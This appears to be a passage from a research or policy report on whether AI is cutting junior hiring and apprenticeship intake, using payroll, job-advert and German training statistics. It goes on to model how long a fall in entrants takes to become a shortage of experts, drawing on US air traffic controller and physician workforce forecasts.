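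| Adjusted for | Gap in employment growth (percentage points) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 17.9 | 3.6 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 17.8 | 4.1 |
| Whether people can do the job from home | 17.3 | 4.0 |
| Share of job adverts offering remote work | 15.2 | 4.6 |
| Share of workers with a degree | 9.1 | 5.3 |
| Interest rates, remote-work adverts and degrees together | 8.0 | 5.7 |

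A gap smaller than about twice its standard error could easily be due to chance, so the last two rows are weak evidence of a gap.

Interest rates are the weakest alternative explanation. The occupations that rate rises usually hurt, such as construction, are mostly not the ones exposed to AI, and the gap kept widening long after rates peaked. But the measure of sensitivity to interest rates is based on changes before 2020, which mainly affected industries that make goods, so it may miss how the 2022 rises affected office work. Excluding technology firms or computer occupations, where overhiring is an obvious alternative explanation, changes the result little.

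A related argument is that the business cycle could explain the fall. When all employers hire less, people who haven't started work yet suffer most, and many people in exposed occupations start at 22 or later because they go to college first. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that they find a similar gap in jobs that don't need a degree and among workers aged 18 to 21.

Remote work is harder to dismiss. Lambert and Schindler (2026), in *The Broken Ladder*, studied 243 million new hires and 407 million job adverts in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia between 2017 and 2025. They explain the possible effect with a model of what a junior is worth to a firm. In simplified form:

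V = (y − w + λS) / (r + λ + d)

y is what the junior adds to output, minus the value of the senior time spent on supervision, and w is the junior's wage. S is the value of a senior to the firm, λ is the rate at which juniors become seniors, r is the discount rate, and d is the rate at which juniors leave. Remote work lowers y by making supervision take longer, and it lowers λ by slowing learning. Both changes make juniors less attractive to hire, as long as a senior is worth more to the firm than a junior. AI that writes juniors' drafts would also lower y, so its effect on hiring data would look much like that of remote work.

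Remote work and AI also affect largely the same occupations. Across 683 occupations, the rankings for remote work and for AI exposure have a correlation of 0.77. When Lambert and Schindler consider either factor alone, it predicts a fall in the junior share of new hires. For example, the junior share fell by about five percentage points more for financial analysts than for carpenters. When they consider both factors together, the remote-work effect remains, but the AI effect shrinks and is often indistinguishable from zero.

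Lambert and Schindler's remote-work score comes from what employers offered in job adverts, while their AI score estimates what a model could do, so remote work might look more important only because it was measured better. They simulated random errors in the AI score and found that the errors would have to be implausibly large to produce their result. They also found that firms that offered remote work in 2021 and 2022 later hired a smaller share of juniors than similar firms that didn't. But Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite research suggesting that firms that took up remote work were later more likely to adopt generative AI. Lambert and Schindler matched firms on exposure to AI and had no data on which of them used it, so some of what they attribute to remote work could be the effect of AI.

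Brynjolfsson and colleagues tried the same method on the payroll data and found the opposite, that AI exposure still predicted a fall in the junior share of hires. They also found a gap in exposed jobs that are hard to do from home, such as bank teller, file clerk and receptionist. But the two teams define juniors differently. The payroll study uses age, while Lambert and Schindler use job titles and work histories, mostly from LinkedIn. A 23-year-old hired under a more senior title is therefore a junior by the first definition but not by the second. Until someone has both age and job level for the same workers, neither result should be taken to refute the other.

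Adjusting for education reduces the gap most, from 17.9 points to 9.1. One possible reason is that the pandemic damaged recent graduates' schooling, so employers want fewer of them. Another is that AI is best at the knowledge people learn from books, in which case adjusting for education also removes part of AI's effect. These explanations are hard to separate because graduates make up no more than 35% of any occupation in the least exposed fifth. But poor schooling can't fully explain the gap, because among occupations with few graduates, the most exposed still lost young workers while the least exposed gained them.

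### A decline that began before ChatGPT

Early in the pandemic, young workers' employment in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI rose relative to the least exposed fifth, peaking in mid-2020 at about 13 percentage points above its 2018–2019 level. This relative employment has since fallen by about 30 points, returning to its 2018–2019 level by November 2022 and then dropping about 17 points below it.

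Brynjolfsson and colleagues argue that if the fall were only the end of a pandemic boom, it should have stopped at the pre-boom level. That is a good reply to the boom theory, but the steady pace of the fall is a problem for the AI theory. On these round figures, exposed occupations lost about 5 points a year both before and after ChatGPT's release. Either AI started causing the fall just as the earlier cause ended, or a cause that predates ChatGPT continued afterwards, with remote work an obvious candidate.

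The Stanford Digital Economy Lab accepts part of this. It notes that, with the broadest set of adjustments, the declines become statistically significant only in 2024, and that other factors probably caused the earlier ones. But the 19% gap its researchers report is measured from November 2022, so it includes more than a year of decline that the lab mostly attributes to other factors.

The evidence that best fits AI as the cause is that the slowdown varies with both workers' age and how people use AI. Using data on how people use Anthropic's model Claude, Brynjolfsson and colleagues find that employment of young workers grew about 10 percentage points less for each additional standard deviation of automation, meaning use in which people hand over the whole task. The effect shrinks with age and almost disappears by 50. Remote work could also hurt young workers most, but it isn't obvious why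 it would do so in the occupations where people delegate tasks to Claude.

### The smaller gap in national surveys

Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations was 13.2 points in the ADP sample. In the American Community Survey, a large annual government survey, it was only 2.2 points and could be zero. Changes in how the Census Bureau weights the survey explain some of the difference. Young people may also have moved to firms outside the ADP sample. For example, a graduate who joins a start-up instead of a bank isn't counted unless the start-up is in the sample's fixed set of firms.

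The gap was similar in both sources for professional, information and financial services, at 23.1 points in the ADP sample and 21.3 in the survey. The sources differ most for education, health and public administration. The finding is therefore more reliable for professions such as law, finance and software than for young workers in general. Lovett considers these same fields most at risk of losing their supply of experts.

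In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) found no significant rise in unemployment among recent American graduates in June, July and August 2026, compared with earlier summers, older graduates or young people without degrees. They expected any effect to be easiest to detect in those months. The result was the same when they included people who wanted a job but weren't officially unemployed.

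*Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a US Census Bureau study of graduates by degree subject, suggests why a profession could still be losing recruits. Among graduates with the most AI-exposed degrees, initial employment fell by 5 percentage points and earnings by 13%, partly because they moved into lower-paying sectors. Where graduates work matters more for predicting a shortage of experts than whether they have a job, because an accounting graduate who works in a shop is employed but isn't learning to audit.

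### Hiring in other countries

Lambert and Schindler find that the junior share of new hires fell in all four countries they study, to between 8 and 11 percentage points below its 2019 level. Interest rates, school closures and labour laws differ between countries, so similar falls suggest a common cause. This is good evidence against a purely American explanation, but remote work also spread through all four countries. In Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI*, the economist David Deming reads their chart as showing a decline from early 2022, before ChatGPT was released. Lambert and Schindler date the break to late 2022.

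Britain has the most contradictory evidence. LinkedIn and the AI & the Future of Work Unit found that hiring in April 2026 was 14% lower than a year earlier and that entry-level hiring was falling at about the same rate. Hiring fell in 30 of 38 entry-level occupations. It fell by 29% for accountants and 27% for software engineers but rose by 25% for retail assistants. This looks like the pattern expected from AI, but it doesn't hold within every field. In engineering, entry-level hiring fell by 19% and senior hiring by 10%, a gap that appeared only in early 2026. In legal work, senior hiring fell by 20% and entry-level hiring by only 12%, so juniors became a larger share of legal hires.

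Job adverts show a clearer relationship with AI. Schlicht's *Canaries in the column*, a post on the Bank of England's staff blog, reports that online adverts fell by 15% in the third of British occupations most exposed to AI, 10% in the middle third and 6% in the least exposed third. A regulator would need data by occupation to see this pattern. It disappears in figures for whole industries, because an industry such as professional services includes both accountants and building staff. However, Schlicht doesn't separate adverts for junior and senior jobs, and thinks it is too early to name a cause because the end of pandemic overhiring, higher labour costs, remote work and AI all overlap.

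Much of Britain's youth employment problem has little to do with AI. British Progress notes that people aged 16 to 24 lost the most jobs in sectors with low AI exposure, such as transport, retail and hospitality. It attributes the losses partly to higher minimum wages for young workers and stricter employment rules.

The recruitment site Jobs.ch analysed 7.3 million job adverts in Switzerland. The number for career starters in 2025 was almost a third below the 2019 to 2022 average, according to The Next Web's *Swiss study finds fewer job ads for career starters*. In fields exposed to AI, the junior share of adverts fell by 16% and the senior share rose by 26%. The economy was also cooling, but that alone would not obviously increase the senior share. Still, employers with many applicants to choose from might ask for more experience.

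Germany looks different. The federal government, answering a question from the Green Party, said that studies by the Institute for Employment Research (IAB) had found no significant decline among young employees due to AI. heise online's *Federal Government* reports that ministers blame economic stagnation for the weak market in IT jobs. They also note that employers kept a record 79% of their trainees in 2024. Those trainees started before most firms used AI, so the figure is reassuring about whether firms keep the trainees they have, but not about how many new ones they will take.

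The Danish evidence is stronger because it doesn't rely on exposure scores. Humlum and Vestergaard asked workers whether they used AI and linked the answers to official employment records. Their 2025 study covered 11 exposed occupations and, according to British Progress's summary, found that earnings stayed within 1% of what they would have been otherwise and hours didn't change. The study covers only the first two years after ChatGPT, when AI systems could do far less than they can now. Earnings and hours also reveal little about people who weren't hired. In America, for example, pay barely moved while employment among young workers fell.

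### What would settle the cause

Most of these studies rank occupations by what AI could do, not by how employers used it. The best test would link data on when each firm started using AI and for which jobs, whom it hired before and after, and what share of its staff worked remotely. Researchers could then compare firms with the same kinds of jobs and the same remote-work policy that differ in their use of AI.

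Brynjolfsson and colleagues can't do this with the payroll records because ADP removes the firms' identities, so they compared American states instead. Employment of young workers in the most exposed jobs fell by about 19% in the states that use Claude most, and the decline was smallest in the states that use it least. But states with many AI users may also have more technology firms and remote workers.

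Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger tried to identify American firms that had adopted AI by looking for job postings that sought people to integrate generative AI into the firm's work. According to British Progress, junior employment at these firms fell by 9% within six quarters, while senior employment was unaffected. This method gives a better comparison than an exposure score, but it would miss firms whose staff bought their own AI subscriptions.

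Firms also don't adopt AI at random. A law firm that is losing clients may buy an AI system and stop hiring graduates, both to save money. Its graduate intake would have fallen even without AI. A growing firm might adopt AI because it has money to invest, and hire more graduates because it has more work, which would make AI look harmless. Researchers could avoid this problem if firms got access at times unrelated to their hiring plans, for example because a supplier introduced its system in one city at a time.

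Even then, the difference between firms with AI and firms without it could understate the total effect. If firms with AI win clients from the others, the others may cut their graduate intake too. Some employers may also stop hiring before they have any AI system, because they expect one to do the work by the time a new graduate is trained. Their hiring would fall before they adopted AI, so AI would appear not to be the cause.

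## Do apprenticeship, trainee and student numbers give warning?

Employers who expect to need fewer skilled people can stop training them before anything else changes. At a German car plant that was due to close, the first sign was the end of the apprenticeship programme, according to IG Metall's *Industry is cutting back on the next generation* (2026). (IG Metall is the metalworkers' union, and it negotiated to keep the plant's 20 yearly places.)

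Hiring figures, such as the payroll data on young Americans, combine people hired for this year's work with people being trained for later. A German apprenticeship contract commits the employer to teaching a whole occupation, usually over two to three and a half years. For many employers, this pays off only if the apprentice stays on afterwards, according to the research institute IAB (2026). An employer that signs a new contract is therefore choosing to train a future specialist because it expects to still need one. Some employers mainly want cheap labour, but they still have to teach the occupation.

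### Places, contracts, completions and retention

Four different numbers can all pass for "training intake", and a fall means something different in each.

| Measure | What a fall could mean |
|---|---|
| Places offered | Employers want fewer future specialists, or have given up looking for applicants |
| Contracts signed | Employers offer fewer places, or young people don't want or don't suit the ones on offer |
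| Completions | Fewer people started a few years ago, or more dropped out |
| Retention (share of newly qualified people whom their employer keeps) | Employers need fewer specialists than they trained, or the newly qualified prefer to leave |

A fall in training places and contracts gives early warning. The number of people completing training falls about three years later, when it is too late to train others to fill the gap.

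The retention rate, the share of newly qualified apprentices whose employers keep them on, is the easiest to misread. In Germany it fell from 79% in 2024, a record that ministers cited, to 75% in 2025, although IAB found that employers kept slightly more people than the year before. The rate fell because more apprentices qualified. The earlier rise was also misleading. The rate rose from 68% in 2015 to 79% in 2024, but completions fell by 12.4%, so for every 68 apprentices employers kept in 2015, they kept only about 69 in 2024.

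### The German figures

Germany has unusually good data on apprentices. In *Der Ausbildungsmarkt im Jahr 2025*, Christ, Neuber-Pohl and colleagues (2025) report the official September count by BIBB, the federal institute for vocational training. Employers and apprentices signed 475,950 new contracts in the year to 30 September 2025, 2.1% fewer than the year before. The number of places offered fell by 4.6%, to 530,334.

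BIBB counts places offered as contracts signed plus places still vacant at the end of September. The fall of about 25,300 places therefore consists of 10,300 fewer contracts and 15,000 fewer vacancies. Young people took places that would have stayed empty a year earlier, so contract numbers alone show less than half of the fall in places offered by employers.

The federal statistical office, Destatis, separately recorded about 461,800 new apprentices in 2025, down 2.8%, according to osna.fm's *German Vocational Training Continues to Decline Despite Shifts in Gender Participation*. *Zwei Erhebungen zu neu abgeschlossenen Ausbildungsverträgen* (Uhly, Flemming and colleagues, 2009) explains why this count never matches BIBB's. BIBB counts contracts signed between October and September that still exist at the end of September. Destatis counts apprenticeships that began in the calendar year and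 had not ended early by 31 December. If an apprentice starts in September and quits during probation in November, only BIBB counts the contract. If an apprentice signs and starts in November, Destatis counts the contract that year and BIBB counts it the next.

The two counts can move in opposite directions, for example when the government changes the number of publicly funded places that fill up late in the year. In 2025 both fell, so the direction is clear. BIBB's count is better for early warning because it comes out in mid-December and also covers vacancies and unplaced applicants. Destatis keeps a record for each apprentice, including exam results and early departures, so it is better for tracking what later happened to an intake.

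More recent figures are worse. In the year to September 2026, employers registered 453,000 company places with the Bundesagentur für Arbeit, the federal employment agency, 31,000 fewer than a year earlier, according to its *Ausbildungsmarktbilanz 2025/26* (2026). Only 40% of registered applicants had started an apprenticeship by the end of September, the lowest share since reunification.

The Bundesagentur für Arbeit publishes its figures monthly, which makes them the earliest available, but registration is voluntary. A change in procedures also left about 6% of places nationally out of the April 2026 figures, which exaggerated the yearly fall by about 6 percentage points, according to the agency's *Der Ausbildungsmarkt* (2026). The agency had issued revised data by July, but a regulator with an automatic trigger might have acted on the error before then.

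### What else could explain the fall

In BIBB's *Angespannte Lage auf dem Ausbildungsmarkt* (2025), BIBB's president called the fall a direct result of the weak economy. DIHK's *Vocational Training Survey 2026* (2026), for which the German chambers of commerce questioned about 14,000 firms, provides good evidence that the economy matters. Of these firms, 29% were offering fewer places than the year before and 13% were offering more. About four in ten firms with a poor business outlook had cut places, but so had 26% of firms with a good outlook, and the economy is a weaker explanation for their cuts. Some firms that cut places blamed a lack of suitable applicants or bad experiences with earlier apprentices.

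By October 2026 the German economy was growing again, yet fewer young people were starting apprenticeships than at any time in over 30 years, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *Ausbildung auf Tiefststand seit der Wende* (2026). The recession could still be the cause, because firms plan apprenticeships months ahead. If growth continues and the 2027 intake still falls, the recession will be a much weaker explanation.

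A smaller population of school leavers can't explain the fall in contracts in 2025, though it would also reduce contracts. Christ and colleagues report that 0.7% more young people wanted an apprenticeship, and that the number still looking at the end of September rose by 19.9%, to 84,400, while vacancies fell. If young people had become scarce or lost interest, vacancies should have risen. A regulator could apply this test to each occupation every year, since it needs only the numbers of vacancies and people still looking.

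These numbers would be particularly useful where applicants are avoiding work that they expect AI to take over. University of Bern researchers analysed millions of searches on Switzerland's main apprenticeship platform and found that interest in office and commercial apprenticeships fell by 18% after ChatGPT came out, according to Swissinfo's *Swiss youth in vocational training seek jobs less prone to automation*. Interest in manual and routine occupations, which people used to consider most at risk from automation, fell by only 3%. However, the study measured searches rather than applications, and a political scientist who surveys Swiss school leavers called the link to AI "still speculative".

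All these figures are harder to interpret because the vacant places are often in different regions or occupations from the ones applicants want. Germany had 54,400 vacant places while 84,400 young people were still looking, because a vacancy in a Bavarian bakery is little use to somebody in Berlin who wants to work in IT. Berlin had 78 places for every 100 people who wanted one, while the Bavarian district of Weiden had 131.

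Some training has also moved elsewhere. IG Metall describes a Berlin company that ended its apprenticeships and gave many of the apprentices' tasks to working students, some of whom may become experts by another route. School-based vocational training, which the apprenticeship counts leave out, had nearly 233,000 new starters in 2025, the most in 20 years, according to the science news service idw. osna.fm's *Nursing Training Rises to Record 64,300 New Contracts* reports that the number of new nursing trainees rose by about 8% to a record 64,300.

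### Comparing occupations in the same year

A recession or a small school-leaving year affects every occupation to some extent, so comparing occupations that are more and less exposed to AI in the same year removes whatever affects both equally. New contracts for IT specialists fell by 14.6% in 2025, compared with 2.1% across all occupations. IG Metall reports a similar fall, 14.3%, for IT occupations as a group.

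This looks like strong evidence that AI is reducing training until one compares individual occupations, using figures from Christ and colleagues.

| Occupation | Main kind of work | New contracts, 2025 | Change from 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IT specialist | Desk | 15,072 | −14.6% |
| Industrial clerk | Desk | 14,097 | −9.9% |
| Lawyers' and notaries' assistant | Desk | 843 | +11.2% |
| Toolmaker | Manual | 1,500 | −17.6% |
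| Machinist | Manual | 3,717 | −12.8% |
| Baker | Manual | 2,337 | +17.2% |

The state of manufacturing explains this table better than AI does. Toolmakers lost a larger share of their intake than clerks did, although language models can do much more of a clerk's work. The occupations that depend on manufacturing shrank, including both desk and machine jobs. Several of the bodies that register the contracts say that recruitment from abroad may explain part of the rise for bakers.

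It is fairer to compare occupations within the same industry. In manufacturing, the intake of industrial clerks fell less than the intake of machinists, which is the opposite of what we would expect if AI were causing the declines.

The fall in IT apprenticeships is harder to dismiss. BWIHK's *Ausbildungsstart 2026* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the chambers of commerce in Baden-Württemberg, a centre of German manufacturing, had 9% fewer new apprenticeship contracts than a year earlier. Contracts for IT specialists fell by 19.1% and for office clerks by 12.9%, while those for bank clerks hardly changed. So IT contracts have fallen faster than the average in both years, and the evidence for other desk jobs is mixed. Employers may be replacing IT apprentices with AI, but a slump in IT spending by struggling manufacturers would produce similar figures.

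### German firms that adopted AI trained more apprentices

Muehlemann (2025), in *Artificial intelligence adoption and workplace training*, compares firms rather than occupations. He followed a representative panel of German firms from 2019 to 2023, some of which adopted AI, though not all in the same year. His method, staggered difference-in-differences, takes the firms that adopted AI in a given year and compares their change in training with the change over the same period at firms that had not yet adopted it. A recession that hits both groups equally therefore doesn't affect the result. The difference shows the effect of AI only if training would have changed by the same amount in both groups without it.

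Among firms that trained apprentices, sustained use of AI was linked to 14% more new apprenticeships. AI use was not linked to whether a firm trained apprentices at all.

This is the best evidence that AI adoption and training can grow together, but it is a weak guide to 2026. The data end about a year after ChatGPT's release, so most of the adoption in the study involved older kinds of AI, such as systems that make predictions or recognise images. Even the apprentices who started in September 2023 signed their contracts before most employers had much experience of generative AI. As with graduate hiring, growing firms may also have been more likely both to adopt AI and to train more people.

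In an earlier version of his paper, with data up to 2021, Mühlemann found that AI adoption reduced continuing training for existing staff. With two more years of data, he found a modest increase instead. He found an increase in apprenticeships both times.

### Trainees in law, accounting, medicine and research

Most of the professions that worry Lovett don't use apprenticeships, and the available counts of their trainees vary a lot:

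- **Medicine:** The American matching programme for residents publishes the number of posts offered and filled in each specialty every year. Medicare limits how many posts it funds, so a fear that AI will replace radiologists, say, would show up sooner in applications than in posts.
- **Law:** The Law Society has long counted training contracts in England and Wales. Since 2021 people have also been able to qualify through work experience with up to four employers, including paralegal work, so training contracts are now only part of the intake. American lawyers have no equivalent traineeship, but the American Bar Association publishes law school enrolment and what graduates are doing ten months later.
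- **Accounting:** Britain's Financial Reporting Council publishes student numbers for the main accountancy bodies. These include people who will never work in audit.
- **Research:** The US National Science Foundation counts graduate students and postdocs in science and engineering at universities. Junior posts in company laboratories are outside that count.

Like other headcounts, these can't show what trainees learn, only whether a profession is still taking in people to teach.

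### When would-be entrants stay away

Young people often decide what to train for before they apply, so their plans can change before trainee numbers do. Swissinfo reports that in a 2024 survey of more than 2,000 young people in Switzerland, office apprenticeships became significantly less popular for the first time in six years. Over 40% of respondents aged 14 to 17 worried that digitalisation could make their skills irrelevant, though only a quarter of respondents expected AI to reduce their opportunities. A fall in popularity may not change intake if there are still more applicants than places.

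University enrolment is another measure of what young people choose, but it includes students in every year of a degree, so a large fall in new entrants can appear as a much smaller fall in the total. If a programme has four equal year groups and only the newest one shrinks, a 12% fall in total enrolment means a 48% fall in new entrants. The number of new entrants would therefore be a better early signal.

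Even mistaken beliefs about AI can cause a shortage of skilled workers. If enough students avoid programming because they expect AI to do it all, and companies still need programmers to check AI-written code in 2035, there will be too few. News of falling junior hiring could discourage students further, so publishing an early warning might make the shortage worse.

The remedy also depends on whether employers are offering fewer training places or fewer people are applying. Subsidies for training places can help in the first case but do little in the second.

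### What would settle the value of intake figures

Germany already has the necessary apprenticeship data, but it lacks a yearly measure of how much people in each occupation and district use AI. BIBB collects new contracts for each occupation and employment district every year, and its database of Destatis apprenticeship records goes back to 1977, according to Uhly, Schmidt and Kroll's *Erläuterungen zum Datensystem Auszubildende (DAZUBI)*. Asking employers about AI use would not be enough, because a workers' survey presented by BIBB found that employers had officially introduced only 40% of the AI use at work.

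With both halves, researchers could compare the same occupation and industry across districts where workers took up AI early and those where they took it up late. If places fell further in the early districts and vacancies did not rise, employers' use of AI would be the likely reason.

Researchers don't need data on AI to start testing whether a fall in intake predicts a shortage of skilled workers. They could take every large fall in an occupation's intake since 1977 and check how often a shortage followed. This would give regulators a first estimate of how many false alarms to expect.

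## How long before fewer entrants mean too few experts?

When intake falls, a regulator needs to know how many years it will take for the number of experts to fall too, and simple arithmetic gives a first estimate.

A hypothetical occupation takes in 1,000 people a year. Everyone stays for 40 years and becomes an expert after 10, so it has 40,000 members, 30,000 of them experts. Then employers give much of the beginners' work to AI systems, and intake falls permanently by 20%, to 800 a year.

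The number of experts doesn't change for the first ten years after the cut, because everyone who reaches the ten-year mark in that time joined before it. Membership shrinks by 200 a year over the same period, so the experts' share of it rises from 75% to 79% and the occupation looks more experienced. After year 10, 800 people become experts each year while 1,000 retire, so the number of experts isn't down 5% until year 17.5.

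| Year | Members | Experts | Experts' share | Share with under five years' experience | Average experience (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40,000 | 30,000 | 75% | 12.5% | 20.0 |
| 2 | 39,600 | 30,000 | 76% | 11.6% | 20.2 |
| 5 | 39,000 | 30,000 | 77% | 10.3% | 20.4 |
| 10 | 38,000 | 30,000 | 79% | 10.5% | 20.8 |
| 17.5 | 36,500 | 28,500 | 78% | 11.0% | 21.1 |
| 40 | 32,000 | 24,000 | 75% | 12.5% | 20.0 |

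Suppose a regulator notices the 5% loss at year 17.5 and immediately restores intake to 1,000 a year. The people who will become experts over the next ten years have already joined, at 800 a year, so the number of experts keeps falling, to 26,500 (12% down) at year 27.5. It stays there until the first small cohort retires in year 40, and doesn't fully recover until year 57.5. If intake had recovered at year 2, the loss would never have exceeded 400 experts, or about 1.3%.

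The same reasoning works for other occupations. Let g be the cut in intake, T the number of years it takes to become an expert, L the length of a career, and x the loss of experts that prompts somebody to act. Then:

year in which the loss reaches x = T + x(L − T)/g

largest loss, if intake recovers in that year = x + gT/(L − T)

The term gT/(L − T) is the loss of experts still to come from small cohorts now in training. It grows with training time, so longer training both delays the warning and increases the loss still to come when the warning arrives.

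| Cut in intake | Years to become an expert | Experts 5% down in | Largest loss if intake then recovers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5 | year 14 | 8% |
| 20% | 10 | year 17.5 | 12% |
| 20% | 15 | year 21 | 17% |
| 50% | 10 | year 13 | 22% |

An employer cannot shorten this delay by hiring experts from a competitor because, as Lovett notes, recruitment can move deep expertise between employers but cannot recreate it on demand.

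### Reading an age pyramid

An age pyramid shows the gap while it is still among the juniors. In the imaginary occupation, the pyramid (drawn by years of experience) starts as a column with 1,000 people at every level. After the cut, the bottom levels have 800 people each, and the narrow part rises by one level a year. By year 3, the pyramid already shows how many people will reach ten years of experience in year 10.

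Two indicators change early. The ratio of entrants to retirements drops from 1.0 to 0.8 in the first year, and the share of members with under five years' experience falls from 12.5% to 10.3% over five years. That share then slowly rises because total membership keeps shrinking. By year 40 it is back at 12.5%, though a fifth of the experts are gone. A regulator who watched only the share could mistake the rise for a recovery, so it is safer to track the number of people at each level.

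Average experience is the worst indicator because it rises for about 21 years after the cut in entrants and is still rising when the occupation has already lost 5% of its experts.

Real age pyramids are less regular, so the choice of retirement figure matters. If few people are near retirement now but many will be in ten years, intake can match this year's retirements and still be far too small. It is better to compare this year's entrants with the retirements expected when those entrants finish training. A pyramid based only on age can also mislead, because someone who joins the field at 45 looks like a veteran.

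### What the arithmetic leaves out

Each of the model's assumptions could change the date, some of them by a lot:

- **Early exits.** If 3% of members also left every year, experts would be 5% down at about year 15 instead of 17.5, because people from the older, larger cohorts would make up less of the total.
- **Later retirement.** Postponing every retirement by 18 months would fill the gap of year 17.5. To make up for the smaller intake permanently, people would have to work 7.5 years longer.
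- **Retraining.** People from neighbouring occupations, or former members who return, might need much less than ten years.
- **Faster learning with AI.** With 800 entrants a year, the occupation would keep its 30,000 experts only if people learned the work in 2.5 years instead of 10. A smaller improvement would still reduce the loss.
- **Falling demand for experts.** If the need for experts shrank each year by just 0.5% of its original level, starting when intake fell, there would never be a shortage.

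With AI, the most important factor is falling demand for experts. A decline of half a percent a year is small compared with the effect AI systems have already had on some kinds of work, so many occupations may never have a shortage. The arithmetic gives only the future number of experts, so someone still has to estimate how many the occupation will need.

The model also assumes that ten years of employment bring ten years of learning, which no headcount can confirm.

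### The air traffic controllers' retirement wave

Air traffic control is an easy test for this kind of forecast, because one agency employs most American civilian controllers and the law makes most of them stop directing traffic at 56. In August 1981 the controllers went on strike, and President Reagan fired the 10,438 who didn't return. *Key Issues Facing the Federal Aviation Administration's Controller Workforce* (Scovel, 2008) reports that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) hired more than 8,700 replacements in 1982 and 1983 and kept hiring heavily until 1991. This left a bulge in the workforce's age distribution instead of a gap, but a bulge moves into older age groups in the same way. Controllers can retire at any age after 25 years of service, so the first replacements would start becoming eligible in large numbers around 2007.

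After the rebuilding, the FAA hired one controller for each one who retired. *Air Traffic Control* (2002), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, warned that this would not be enough. The average controller was 43, and 68% of the workforce would be eligible to retire by 2011, with the largest number becoming eligible in 2007. Training took two to four years, and up to five at the busiest sites, but the FAA generally recruited a replacement only after somebody had left. It hired 358 people in 2001 and forecast that 722 controllers would leave in 2006. The ratio of hires to current departures would have looked normal because the two roughly matched, but the FAA was hiring only about half as many people as it expected to lose five years later.

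Officials at eight of the FAA's nine regional offices wanted to hire ahead of the retirements. Headquarters told GAO that it had met its staffing goals so far and saw no sign that this would change.

As GAO predicted, retirements of controllers hired in the early 1980s peaked in 2007 (FAA, *Air Traffic Controller Workforce Plan 2025*), but the FAA had forecast far too few of them. In 2001 it expected 423 retirements in 2006 and 569 in 2007. The actual numbers were 583 and 828, or 38% and 46% higher (Dillingham 2008, *Federal Aviation Administration*). Even the FAA's later forecasts for those years were 20% and 15% below the actual numbers.

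The FAA knew how old its controllers were, but not how soon they would choose to leave. The share of retirements that came within two years of eligibility rose from 33% in 2005 to 42% in 2007, and the FAA accepted that a dispute over a new contract might be part of the reason. Its earlier forecasts may have erred in the opposite direction. A 1997 GAO report, titled *Aviation Safety* like the one from 1986, found that the FAA could be overstating retirements for 1999 to 2002 because it used assumptions about eligibility instead of controllers' actual ages and years of service.

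A lack of funding then delayed the response. The FAA announced that it would hire 1,250 controllers a year, but the White House allotted enough for only 595 trainees in 2006, according to AINonline's *DOT Auditing Controller Hiring Efforts* (2006). The FAA eventually hired 1,116 that year and 1,815 in 2007, up from an average of 467 a year from 2002 to 2005. Most of the new controllers were therefore still in training when retirements peaked.

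Total headcount showed almost none of this. Between April 2004 and April 2008 it rose by 43, to 14,580, while the number of fully certified controllers fell by 11% and the number in training rose by 64%. Scovel, the Transportation Department's inspector general, asked the FAA to publish the two groups separately for each location. The FAA refused, saying the information would be of little use to readers. GAO's *Aviation Safety* had criticised the FAA in 1986 for lumping the groups together, when only 66% of controllers were fully qualified against a goal of 75%. The FAA's recent plans do list them separately.

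The simple model also leaves out a limit on how fast controllers can be trained. Only those who have been fully certified for at least six months can teach trainees on the job, so a shortage of experts slows the training of new ones. At the end of 2007 a quarter of controllers had less than five years' experience, and Dillingham calculated that this could reach 59% by 2011. A regulator would therefore need to treat a high share of newcomers as a warning, as well as the low share that was the warning in the imaginary occupation.

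The shortage has continued since that wave ended. The FAA's *Air Traffic Controller Workforce Plan 2026* counts about 11,000 certified controllers against a target of 12,563. It attributes an earlier fall in headcount to 2013 through 2015, when hiring was 1,362 people short of plan after budget cuts, and says the 2019 government shutdown and the pandemic disrupted hiring and training again. Overtime cost $259 million in 2025, up from $53 million in 2013.

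Hiring more trainees doesn't add an equal number of experts. The FAA plans to hire 2,200 trainees in 2026 and expects to lose 743 at its academy. In 2025 it also paid almost 400 controllers and supervisors about $31,000 each to postpone retirement. The FAA credits the bonus with keeping them, but retirements that year were slightly higher than it had projected, so some of those it paid would probably have stayed anyway.

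Even with such good records, the estimated shortage depends on an assumption about how much of their time controllers can spend directing traffic. Aaron Cooper reported for CNN in May 2026 that the FAA had earlier said it would need 14,633 certified controllers, but then revised that assumption. The revision alone cut the estimated shortage from about 3,600 to about 1,600.

### Forecasts of physician numbers

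Forecasters have had even more trouble with the number of physicians America needs. In 1980 a federal advisory committee, GMENAC, forecast a surplus of 70,000 physicians by 1990 and 145,000 by 2000, and it recommended that medical schools admit fewer students. In the 1990s forecasters still predicted a surplus for 2000, but their figures ranged from 31,000 to 165,000, according to California Healthline's *Physician Surplus*. Another federal body, the Council on Graduate Medical Education, had also warned of too many specialists, but in 2004 a draft report for the council forecast a shortage of about 85,000 physicians by 2020 and recommended expanding medical schools by 15%.

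Green, Dodoo and colleagues (2004), in *The Physician Workforce of the United States*, compared earlier forecasts with what happened. GMENAC and others had forecast supply with a more detailed version of the cohort model, starting with the existing physicians, adding new ones each year and subtracting those who retired or died. This worked well over twenty years. GMENAC had expected 643,000 physicians in 2000, and by its own definition there were 674,000, less than 5% more. Two later forecasts of supply were about as close.

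Estimating need worked badly. GMENAC tried to estimate how much illness there would be, how long it would take to treat and how many physicians that would require. By its ratios, one physician could serve about 523 people. In 2004, when the council's draft forecast a shortage, the United States had one physician for every 376 people, almost 40% more physicians than the ratios called for.

A warning can also prove wrong because people act on it. *The Expanding Physician Supply and Health Policy* points out that GMENAC's forecast of 145,000 surplus physicians assumed no early and strong intervention. But intervention cannot explain an error in this forecast, because slightly more physicians arrived than GMENAC had expected. If they were not a surplus, GMENAC had underestimated the need for physicians.

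A surplus or shortage is a small difference between two large numbers, supply and demand, so a modest error in either can reverse it. The shortage of 85,000 physicians forecast for 2020 was about 9% of the expected supply. If each had been able to do 9% more work than the forecasters assumed, most of the shortage would have disappeared.

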